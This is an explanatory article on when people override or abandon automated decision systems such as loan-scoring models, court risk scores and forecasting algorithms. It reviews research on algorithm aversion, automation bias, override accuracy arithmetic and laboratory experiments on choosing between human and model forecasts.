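# When Organisations Overrule or Abandon Working Automated Systems, and the Effect on Oversight

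## Overruling, abandoning and overseeing: the terms and where the question came from

Banks, courts, hospitals, shops and investment funds use automated systems to recommend or make decisions, and many of these organisations keep a person who can intervene. Psychologists, economists, engineers and lawyers have studied what that person does. Some people reject good advice from a machine, and some accept bad advice. Occasionally, an organisation switches off a system that was performing better than its replacement.

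An invented example illustrates most of the terms. Suppose each branch of a lender receives 1,000 applications for personal loans a month. A scoring model, which is a formula that estimates the chance of repayment from recorded facts such as income and past missed payments, recommends approving or declining each one. Over the past two years, the model's recommendations have been right for 85% of applicants. The loan officers would have been right for 78% if they had judged the same applications without it. The officers make the final decision, and they still go against the model's recommendation on one application in ten.

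Each officer is an *overseer*, a person with the authority to accept, change or stop an automated system's output. An *override* is an overseer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation or action in a particular case. The *override rate* is the share of cases that overseers override, here 10%. Some overrides have a good reason, such as an applicant's explanation that the missed payments date from a month in hospital. The model has no field for this explanation, which is *soft information*, a fact about a case that is hard to record as data. Other overrides have a worse reason. If the lender pays its officers a bonus for every loan they make, they have a motive to turn declines into approvals. The lender then has an *agency problem*, a conflict between what earns the decision-maker a reward and what the organisation wants.

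### Accepting, overriding, restricting, abandoning

A loan officer handling a single application can accept the model's recommendation or override it. The lender's managers can also restrict the model, for instance by letting it decide only on loans below £10,000 and sending the rest to staff. Or they can stop building or using it altogether, which is called *abandonment*.

Overriding, restricting and abandoning a model should be treated separately because each needs different evidence to justify it. An override is a judgement about one applicant, so an officer who thinks highly of the model in general can still make one. Justifying a restriction requires evidence that the model does worse than the staff on a whole class of cases, here the large loans. Abandonment affects every future case, so the fair comparison is between the whole current process and its replacement, including their costs.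 The acts can also occur independently, since a lender could override its model every day for years without considering abandoning it, or abandon a model that its officers rarely overrode.

### What "working" means

A *working system* is one that does better than the available alternatives on a stated measure, even though it makes errors. The lender's model is wrong about 150 applicants in every 1,000 and still works. But the claim that a system works means little unless someone specifies the measure, the alternative and the period. A more accurate model can lose more money than a less accurate one if its mistakes fall on the largest loans. An accuracy of 85% is better than the 78% that officers manage but worse than a rival model's 90%. And a model fitted to data from years of full employment may fail in the first recession.

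The choice of measure already mattered in what may be the earliest comparison of a formula with expert forecasters, which the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928. For each of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists gave their own forecasts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided, while the count gave an answer for everyone. Grove and Meehl call this a clear win for the count. That is true for a parole board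 that worries about failures and has to rule on every prisoner, but a board that cared mainly about spotting good prospects could have preferred the psychiatrists' forecasts.

Grove and Meehl recommend rechecking any formula that has been in use for several years, though they knew of no general finding on how long it takes for a formula's weights to become outdated. They add that changes in the world also make experts' habits less reliable.

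### Four outcomes

A yes-or-no decision with one system and one overseer can end in four ways. The last two columns of the table show a month at two of the invented lender's branches. In this example, the right answer for every applicant eventually becomes known, but a real lender rarely learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid.

| System's output | Overseer | Result | North branch | South branch |
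|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | A correct output stands | 820 | 770 |
| Right | Overrides | The overseer spoils a correct output | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong | Follows | An error gets through | 80 | 130 |
| Wrong | Overrides | The overseer catches an error | 70 | 20 |

Officers at both branches overrode 100 of 1,000 recommendations, so a manager who looked only at the override rate would see no difference between them. At North, 70 of those overrides corrected an error, giving an *override accuracy* (the share of overrides in which the system was wrong and the overseer's choice was right) of 70%. North ended the month with 890 correct decisions, compared with the 850 the model alone would have given. At South, override accuracy was 20% and the branch ended with 790 correct decisions, only 10 more than its officers would have reached with no model.

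North has *effective oversight*: its officers catch enough of the system's errors, without spoiling too many correct outputs, to improve results. (Where every mistake costs the same, a yes-or-no override has to be right more than half the time to pay.)

*Algorithm aversion* means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. It leads to the errors in the second row. *Automation bias* means following an automated recommendation, or missing a problem the system fails to flag, when other available information shows that the system is wrong. It leads to the errors in the third row, as does *complacency*, which means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. Aversion and automation bias are opposite errors, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. If South's managers tell their officers to trust the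 model more, there should be fewer than 80 spoiled decisions, but there may well be more than 130 uncaught errors.

Even the full table does not prove that anybody is biased. Some of the 80 applicants whom South's officers got wrong would have looked like exceptions to any sensible person with the file open. An error can be attributed to automation bias only if the officer had evidence that could have been used to catch it. If 40 of the 130 files held a payslip that contradicted the stated income, those 40 may be cases of automation bias, and the other 90 may be errors that nobody in the branch could have seen. A low override rate is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the officers have stopped looking or that the model is seldom wrong. *Algorithm appreciation*, which means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, would also lower the rate, but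 would do no harm where the algorithm deserved the extra weight.

### The better method that people did not use

Decades before anyone spoke of algorithm aversion, researchers were asking why people turn down a better method. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared expert judgement with formulas. In clinical prediction a person thinks the evidence over, perhaps with colleagues, while in statistical prediction a formula or table gives the answer. The two terms describe how information is combined, not what kind of information it is, since a formula can include a nurse's impression of a patient and a psychiatrist can consider test scores.

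Two early studies compared predictions made by formula with those made by professionals. In 1941 Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It had 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' own interpretations of the patient's character, and Wittman set the weights by judgement. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatric staff, and for 85% of those who did not improve, against 49%. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation. The counsellors interviewed the students and read personality scores, an interest inventory and an eight-page form. The equation used only an aptitude score and the school record, both of which the counsellors also had. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors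 did, and men's grades significantly better.

Meehl found about 20 such studies. In every one, by Grove and Meehl's later count, the statistical method was equal or superior. (Meehl had scored a single study for the clinicians, and a correction to its statistics turned that into a tie.)

Two numbers can match an interview partly because a formula is consistent. Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians who had read the same personality-test profiles and fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings. Each equation then predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it copied, because it applied the clinician's own weights the same way every time. Other researchers have repeated this small effect in 15 studies.

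A linear model predicts an outcome by adding up weighted facts (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …), and the weights matter less than one would expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes distinguished proper models, whose weights give the best possible prediction, from improper ones, whose weights are set by cruder methods. The crudest method puts the facts on a common scale and weights them equally. Dawes presented evidence that even equally weighted models beat clinical intuition at predicting a number from other numbers.

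*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells one of the examples, a formula that judges a marriage by whether the couple has sex more often than they argue. In one set of data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse. The example illustrates how simple a useful formula can be, but it covers only 42 couples and does not show whether the formula would beat an expert, because nobody tested it against a marriage counsellor.

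The systematic evidence came from Grove and several colleagues, who gathered 136 studies of health and human behaviour containing 617 separate comparisons. They counted a study as favouring the formula or the experts only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the experts and 64 were roughly level. The 8 had no obvious feature in common, such as a field or type of expert. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had more information than the formula used. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full account, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

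Almost half of those results are ties, and in a tie the choice between the two methods depends on price. Grove and Meehl lean towards the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a clerk with a formula. But they also mention a commercial computer reading of a personality test that cost about $30. Most clinicians they had watched did the same job in 10 to 40 minutes, which would cost only $5 to $20 at a rate of perhaps $30 an hour.

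A larger gap between this research and the lender's problem is that most of the studies compare an expert with a formula, whereas a loan officer sees the formula's answer first and then decides whether to depart from it. Grove and Meehl had little patience with practitioners who said they used both methods, because the two can disagree. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the committee predicts the opposite, somebody still has to admit or reject the applicant. They did allow for exceptions. In Meehl's example, an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. In 1996, Grove and Meehl could not name a single study of how often experts are right when they think they have found such an exception.

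Formulas had done at least as well as professionals in 128 of 136 studies, yet most professionals went on deciding by judgement. Grove and Meehl thought poor scientific training was probably the biggest reason, since many psychologists had never heard that anyone had made the comparison. They also suggested fear of unemployment, professional pride, attachment to theories, a feeling that statistics dehumanise patients, and dislike of machines that outdo people. They had no experiments to support this list; laboratory work on how people react to an algorithm's mistakes came later. The list also mixes ignorance of the evidence, which a good lecture might fix, with motives that people who understand the evidence can still have. For example, a social worker may understand it perfectly well but suspect that a formula would let the court dispense with 18 of its 20 report writers.

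### Pilots and plant operators

Engineers and psychologists who studied cockpits, ships and factories looked at a different situation, in which the automation was already running and a person's job was to watch it. People often trusted the automation too much. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system failed and the crew did not notice. Others trusted it too little, such as paper-mill operators who refused to work with automatic controllers.

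In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave this field four terms. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance.

Misuse roughly corresponds to automation bias and complacency, and disuse to aversion. Disuse, though, describes what an operator does, whatever the motive. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause. An alarm might catch 99% of faults and sound wrongly in only 1% of fault-free hours. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, a million hours contain 100 faults. The alarm catches 99 of them but also sounds falsely about 10,000 times, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. An operator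 who learns to ignore it is engaging in disuse and will eventually ignore a real fault, but may have no prejudice against machines. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the faults are.

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, start from the finding that operators often both misuse and disuse automation. The two errors can share a cause. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) includes among the shared causes failing to recognise that there is a choice between the machine and manual control, and misjudging how well either would perform. It is less certain how far findings from the cockpit apply elsewhere. The National Academies, in a report on air traffic control, noted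 similar effects of automation in medicine, shipping and process control but expected only some of them to carry over to controllers.

The research that began with Meehl has no counterpart to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, because it compares an expert with a formula and takes the expert's job as given. Suppose the lender, pleased with its model, dismisses most of its loan officers and gives the rest three minutes for each file. The remaining officers will follow nearly every recommendation, and more errors will get through. In the table of outcomes, this looks like a failure by the officers. It is also abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because the managers defined the officers' job as whatever the automation left over.

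## When an override should improve a decision: the theory

Meehl's professor with the broken leg is an easy case for an override, because the equation has no entry for broken legs. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, generalises the idea. A system uses recorded facts (*X*), such as age, charges and criminal history, to predict an outcome (*Y*), for example whether a defendant will miss a court date after release. A judge can read *X* too, but also sees facts that the data leave out (*U*), such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. Noise (*ε*), like tiredness or a striking cue that predicts little, also affects the judge.

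The system's prediction is therefore *f*(*X*) and the judge's is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *f* and *g* are the ways each turns information into a prediction. An override can improve on the system's prediction if it draws on *U*, but if it reflects only noise, any improvement is luck. People also weigh *X* less consistently than a formula does, which is why Goldberg's equations, modelled on clinicians' judgements, predicted more accurately than the clinicians themselves.

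*U* and noise can look alike. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count remorse as *U* and demeanour as noise, but a judge watching a defendant's face may be unable to tell them apart. Only data on outcomes can show which cues deserve attention, and the results may be counterintuitive. For example, one group of US judges who did worse than an algorithm tended to jail defendants from out of state, though an out-of-state address predicted little.

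### The arithmetic of overriding

Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *o* the override rate and *p* the override accuracy. In a two-way decision, such as approving or declining a loan, every override either corrects an error or creates one, because the opposite of a wrong answer is the right one. Overrides add *op* correct decisions and remove *o*(1 − *p*), so the accuracy under oversight is

*a* + *op* − *o*(1 − *p*) = *a* + *o*(2*p* − 1).

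Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its overseers override 8% of its recommendations and are right in 30% of those overrides. The share of correct decisions falls to 0.90 + 0.08 × (0.60 − 1) = 0.868. In 1,000 applications, the 80 overrides correct 24 wrong decisions and make 56 correct ones wrong, leaving 868 correct decisions instead of 900.

The lender would do better without these overseers, even though they are three times better than chance at finding the model's mistakes. The model is wrong one time in ten, so if they had picked 80 applications to override at random, only about 8 would have been errors.

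The same habits do more damage when the system improves. A model that is 99% accurate makes only 10 errors in 1,000 applications. If the officers still override 80, at most 10 of those overrides can be right. Even if they find all 10 errors, the other 70 overrides are wrong, and accuracy falls from 99% to 93%. A lender that replaces its model should therefore not expect the old override rate to suit the new one.

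When a decision has three or more options, overrides can be right slightly less often and still improve accuracy, because some replace one wrong answer with another and leave accuracy unchanged. The gain in accuracy is *o*(*p* − *s*), where *s* is the share of overrides that spoil a correct output.

### How strong the evidence has to be

An officer with a single file needs to know whether an override is more likely than not to be right. If the officer has seen only the recommendation, the odds that the system is wrong are (1 − *a*) to *a*, or 1 to 9 for a system that is 90% accurate. By Bayes' rule, the officer should multiply those odds by the *likelihood ratio* of any new evidence, which is how many times more often such evidence turns up when the system is wrong than when it is right. The evidence justifies an override only if its likelihood ratio exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 9 for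 a 90% accurate system and 99 for a 99% accurate one.

These figures are hard to reach. Suppose letters from a hospital appear in 40 of the 100 files that the model gets wrong and in 90 of the 900 that it gets right. The likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4. A letter raises the chance that the model is wrong from 10% to 31%, which would make many officers uneasy about following the model. But an officer who overrode the model in all 130 cases would correct 40 decisions and make 90 correct ones wrong.

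The *a* in this rule should be the system's accuracy on cases like the one at hand, which can be far from its average accuracy. If a model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 55%, contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 1.2 is enough to overturn its approval. Evidence counts only for what it adds to *X*. If the model has already marked an applicant down for missed payments, an officer who marks the applicant down again for the same payments is using no new evidence.

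### When one mistake costs more than the other

A lender usually loses more by making a bad loan than by turning away a good one. Let *p* be the proportion of overrides that are correct, *G* the saving when an override corrects an error, and *L* the loss when an override spoils a correct output. Overriding gives a net gain on average if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so the break-even value of *p* is *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are equal, this is one half.

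Suppose a default costs the lender £5,000 and turning away a good borrower costs it £1,000 in lost profit. An officer who declines an applicant against the model's advice saves £5,000 if right and loses £1,000 if wrong, so needs to be right only one time in six to break even. An officer who approves one against its advice needs to be right five times in six. The required likelihood ratio becomes *a*/(1 − *a*) multiplied by *L*/*G*, where *a* is the model's accuracy, *L* is the loss from a wrong override and *G* is the gain from a correct one. If the model's approvals and declines are each 90% accurate, the required ratio is 1.8 for overriding an approval and 45 for overriding a decline.

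A well-designed model would already take these costs into account, though, which changes what counts as an error. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) states that a decision-maker choosing between a safe and a risky action should take the risk only if the chance of a bad outcome is no higher than *c*<sub>I</sub>/(*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>), where *c*<sub>I</sub> is the cost of needless caution and *c*<sub>II</sub> is the cost of a risk that goes wrong.

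The lender's limit is a one-in-six chance of default, so the model should decline an applicant with a 30% chance. An officer may correctly object that most such applicants repay, but that alone is not a reason to override. Approving would be profitable on average only above an 83% chance of repayment, and the officer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 to raise the estimate from 70% to 83%.

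### Overseers who pay a price for disagreeing

So far the overseer has wanted exactly what the organisation wants. McLaughlin and Spiess change only that. In their model, the overseer suffers an extra penalty, which the organisation does not share, for a mistake made against the recommendation. The penalty may come from audits or blame. It may also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains, if people judge their results against what the recommended action would have given.

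If mistakenly releasing a defendant is as bad as mistakenly jailing one, a judge should release any defendant whose risk of offending or absconding is 50% or less. But suppose a mistaken release hurts the judge three times as much when the system recommended jail. In those cases, the judge's limit falls from 1/(1 + 1) to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The judge will then jail defendants with a risk of 30% or 40%, and whatever *U* revealed about them is wasted.

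An example from the paper shows how much this can matter. The human and the machine each receive a different random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. In one version, the machine reports only whether its number is above or below one half. In another, it can also answer "don't know", which it does for numbers in the middle third. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the shares of wrong decisions are as follows.

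| Advice | Mistakes against advice hurt no more than others | They hurt three times as much | They hurt so much that the human never departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| "Safe" or "risky" | 12.5% | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| "Safe", "risky" or "don't know" | 8.3% | 9.7% | 13.9% |

In one setting, advice halves the error rate of a person who is not afraid to depart from it, but two-way advice is worthless to someone who never dares to. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some other settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation, and that the fear of departing from advice can never improve the organisation's results.

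The "don't know" answer helps everyone, because three messages carry more information than two. It helps the worried human more (5.9 percentage points against 4.2) because some decisions then escape the extra penalty. If the machine shows a risk score instead of a recommendation, hiding mid-range scores can improve decisions for the same reason, even though it gives the human less information.

The model adds a disincentive to disagree, which always pushes people towards the recommendation. It could therefore explain a branch that lets errors through, but not one whose officers override too often.

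### Advice designed around the person who gets it

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) splits the result of an assisted decision into the outcome if the person always followed the recommendation and the gain or loss from departing from it. In the accuracy formula, *a* is the first part and *o*(2*p* − 1) is the second.

The most accurate system may therefore not be the best adviser. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and makes errors that officers can recognise. They override 6% of its recommendations, and 80% of those overrides are correct. A second model is right 92% of the time, but its errors look just like its correct answers. Officers also override 6% of its recommendations, but only 30% of those overrides are correct. The lender ends up with 93.6% correct decisions using the first model and 89.6% using the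 second.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms, assigned at random. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would take advice only when they were unsure. They outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. This is an uncommon result. In a review they cite of 53 articles that measured people, algorithms and the two together, the combination performed best in only 16. However, making hypothetical hiring decisions online is very different from managing a branch, and a designer who wants to copy the method needs evidence or good assumptions about where people go wrong and when they will take advice.

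When one decision affects the next, an occasional override can do far more harm than the accuracy formula implies. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a person who sometimes follows an algorithm's plan and otherwise reverts to the old practice. Even rare departures from the plan can make the results arbitrarily worse than those of either the plan or the old practice. For instance, a plan might stop one drug on Monday because it starts a stronger one on Tuesday, and a doctor who accepts the first step but rejects the second leaves the patient with neither. In other cases, mixing the two gives better results than either alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend testing how a system's results change with how often people follow it, before anyone uses the system.

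In Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues changed the recommended box size for orders where the packer was more likely than not to reject it. Rejections fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

Advice can also affect how hard people look for *U*. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model someone who receives advice and then decides how much more to find out, which takes time or effort. If only two states are possible, such as ill or well, advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision, even when it replaces some of the checking. With three states, advice can make decisions worse on average. In their example, treatment greatly helps patients with a severe condition, slightly helps low-risk patients and harms a group in between. Advice can make a doctor sure enough to skip worthwhile tests. As the advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse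 before they get better.

The reassuring result for two states assumes a doctor who interprets advice perfectly and loses nothing by disagreeing. These assumptions explain why it seems to conflict with the finding that a simple recommendation can be worse than none.

### Outcomes that a decision hides

This arithmetic depends on *p*, which an organisation often cannot measure. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. The company had repayment records only for the loans that its officers had approved. If a model would have declined one of those loans, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had defaulted, but if it would have approved someone the officers had declined, there was no repayment record to check. This is the *selective-label problem*, in which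 the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or label.

Suppose a lender's officers and a model it is considering disagree about 110 of 1,000 past applications. The officers approved 50 that the model would have declined, and 30 of those borrowers defaulted, so the model would have made 10 more correct decisions than the officers in this group. The officers declined the other 60, which the model would have approved. If all 60 would have repaid, the model is ahead by 70 correct decisions overall, and if all 60 would have defaulted, it is behind by 50.

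If the people deciding also used *U*, the lender cannot fill the gap by assuming that declined applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make this point about jailed and released defendants. The same gap makes it hard to judge overrides once a model is in use. When officers override the model, the lender can learn whether they were right to approve an applicant, but not whether they were right to decline one.

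A randomised trial can supply part of the missing information. In the paper D'Amour was commenting on, Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse trials in which decision-makers get a system's advice on only some cases, chosen at random. Random assignment gives both groups of cases the same expected share of people who would default, so the unknown part cancels out when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's. They can then measure what the advice adds, but they can only estimate a range for how well the system would do with no human involved. A lender can therefore use such a trial to decide whether to give its officers a model, but the trial may not settle whether to let the model decide alone.

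An overseer who tries to learn from experience has the same difficulty. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who does not know whether a machine is better or worse than they are at deciding who needs a biopsy. The doctor makes the best choice for each patient, but only after performing a biopsy do they learn whether the machine was right and revise their opinion of it.

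Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients need a biopsy. A better machine would flag 45 of them, along with 95 healthy people. A worse machine would flag 35 of them and 190 healthy people. A doctor who biopsies only the patients flagged by the better machine sees 45 hits and 95 false alarms. Each hit raises the odds that the machine is the better one by a factor of about 1.3, and each false alarm halves them, so the doctor's opinion of a good machine falls. The doctor doesn't see the best evidence in its favour, which is the 855 healthy patients it did not flag, because nobody performed a biopsy on them.

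Once trust has fallen far enough, the doctor goes back to personal judgement and biopsies some patients whom the machine did not flag. The results give the doctor fuller evidence about the machine, and trust recovers. de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the machine is better and patients who need action are rare enough, the doctor's belief never settles, and the doctor keeps overriding the machine from time to time, indefinitely.

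A doctor can make the opposite mistake when the machine is worse and many patients need action. If 600 of 1,000 patients need a biopsy, the worse machine flags 420 of them and 80 healthy people. A doctor who follows it sees that most flagged patients needed the biopsy, but sees none of the 180 patients it missed, and may become permanently convinced that the machine is better.

A persistent override is not necessarily algorithm aversion, since these results show that someone with no dislike of machines could behave the same way. But the results depend on a doctor who ignores a lot of available information. The better machine flags 140 patients in 1,000 and the worse one 225, so a doctor who knew how common the disease was could tell them apart by counting flags. Real doctors can also read published trials, and they may hear about a missed patient who comes back ill.

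### What the models assume away

Most of these models treat the system's accuracy as fixed. If a recession cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, the likelihood ratio needed for an override falls from 9 to 1.5, and officers who keep the old standard will let many errors through. Officers can use the formula to calculate the right standard for any accuracy, but they need another way to detect that accuracy has changed.

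Past data can also mislead when nothing has changed. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study a limited kind of override in which a manager caps an algorithm's output. For example, the algorithm might recommend charging $5.10 for a gallon of fuel, and the manager might cap the price at $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. If the algorithm keeps getting closer to the best price as data accumulate, and the manager's rule does not improve, the cap usually adds nothing. But it can help, even with plenty of data, if the algorithm ignores competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted records.

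The accuracy formula does not include blame. McLaughlin and Spiess treat it only as a fixed penalty for being wrong after disagreeing with a recommendation, although people can also be blamed for following a bad one.

The formula also scores every decision by whether it matches *Y*, but the overseer may have other aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that sentencing judges also consider deterrence and just punishment. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant for a grave crime may have predicted the risk correctly. Researchers call this the *omitted-payoff problem*. Low override accuracy could come from poor judgement or from a legitimate aim that the system was not set up to serve, and it is impossible to tell which from records of who reoffended.

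## Laboratory experiments on people who reject a better algorithm

A loan officer who keeps overriding a good model may have information the model lacks, or may never learn whether declined applicants would have repaid. In a laboratory, experimenters can rule out these explanations by giving the person and the model the same facts, paying only for accuracy and revealing every outcome. If people still choose the worse forecaster, the cause is probably something they believe or feel about the model or themselves.

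### Choosing a forecaster after seeing its errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each of a series of real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each one's later performance as a percentile among classmates. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same facts, using data on hundreds of earlier students.

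The experimenters randomly assigned these people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the answers. A third did both, and the fourth skipped the practice stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay in a round of 10, with $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all 10 forecasts, so rejecting the model was more like abandoning it than overriding it in a particular case.

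The model was far from perfect, but it would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. Even so, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not make people significantly less likely to rely on them. Across the five experiments, the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts were, as a group, among the least likely to choose the model, even though it had the smaller average error for 83% of them.

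In two of the experiments, people recruited online ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers. Their average error was almost twice the model's. In the first, with 410 people, seeing the model perform again reduced the share who chose it, but among those who had seen the model beat them, the drop was small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). A repeat with 1,036 people gave stronger evidence of a drop in this group (*p* = 0.002).

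The effect was not always large. One analysis of the repeat covered only people who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would. Of those who had not seen it perform, 63% chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Some loss of confidence was justified. People in the repeat who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. (They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2.) People who had watched the model lowered their estimate to about 15, which was still too high. It is harder to justify betting on the human forecasts, as most people who had seen the model perform did across the five experiments. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts put the model's average error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3, so on average they knew the model was better.

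One reason is that most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Another may be that participants hoped the human forecasters would improve. They rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing facts consistently, but rated people better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. The admissions task gave little support for that hope. People who practised alongside the model were off by 26.7 percentiles on average, and in the paid round the average error for all participants was 26.6.

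Attachment to one's own judgement also seems to matter. In the last experiment, people chose between the model and an earlier participant's forecasts. Seeing the model perform again made them less likely to choose it, but overall they chose it more often than people who were choosing between the model and their own forecasts. When forecasts earned money for coming within 20 percentiles of the truth, a lenient target, people became more confident in themselves but not in the model, and fewer of them chose it.

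### Letting people adjust the forecast

People who dislike relying on a forecaster they know will make mistakes might accept it if they could correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) with 288 people who predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. Everyone learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with any number they liked.

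The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose a model that they could not change. When they could adjust its forecasts, 71% chose it with a limit of 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. An adjustment of two percentiles can do little to reduce a typical error of 17.5, so people probably wanted some say in the forecast rather than a chance to fix it. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test limits below 2 or above 10.

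In a third experiment, 818 people used one method for 10 forecasts, learned how well they had done and then picked a method for 10 more. More than 80% of every group kept using the model in some form. The average errors in the second round were as follows.

| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, with free adjustments | 20.3 |
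| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

People chose these methods themselves, so careless forecasters may have favoured some of them. But the experimenters randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors overall. The limit kept their forecasts closer to the model's.

Getting more people to use an algorithm does not always improve their forecasts. In an experiment from an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, 1,040 people did the airline task. Letting participants replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts raised the share who chose it from 47% to 77%, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of participants who had to use all of the model's forecasts or none. Some who chose the model changed its forecasts so much that they lost most of the benefit of using it.

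Letting people adjust forecasts slightly also makes them more willing to use another person's forecasts. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, reported in the 2016 paper, permission to adjust by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. People seem reluctant to commit themselves to any judgement other than their own, but less reluctant when they have a little control over the result.

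A tight limit has a drawback that these experiments could not show, because the participants had no information that the model lacked. A loan officer with soft information may have good reason to move a score by 20 points, which a limit of 2 points would prevent. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters have important facts the algorithm lacks.

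### Giving more weight to an algorithm's advice

In the 2015 experiments, most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model. The experiments therefore did not show that people dislike algorithms in general, although other researchers often cite them as proof of this. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested the general claim by comparing advice from an algorithm with advice from people.

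In most of their experiments, a participant made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The *weight on advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moved:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163, and settles on 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 45%. Everyone in an experiment received the same numbers as advice and only the label differed, so the quality of the advice could not explain a difference between the groups.

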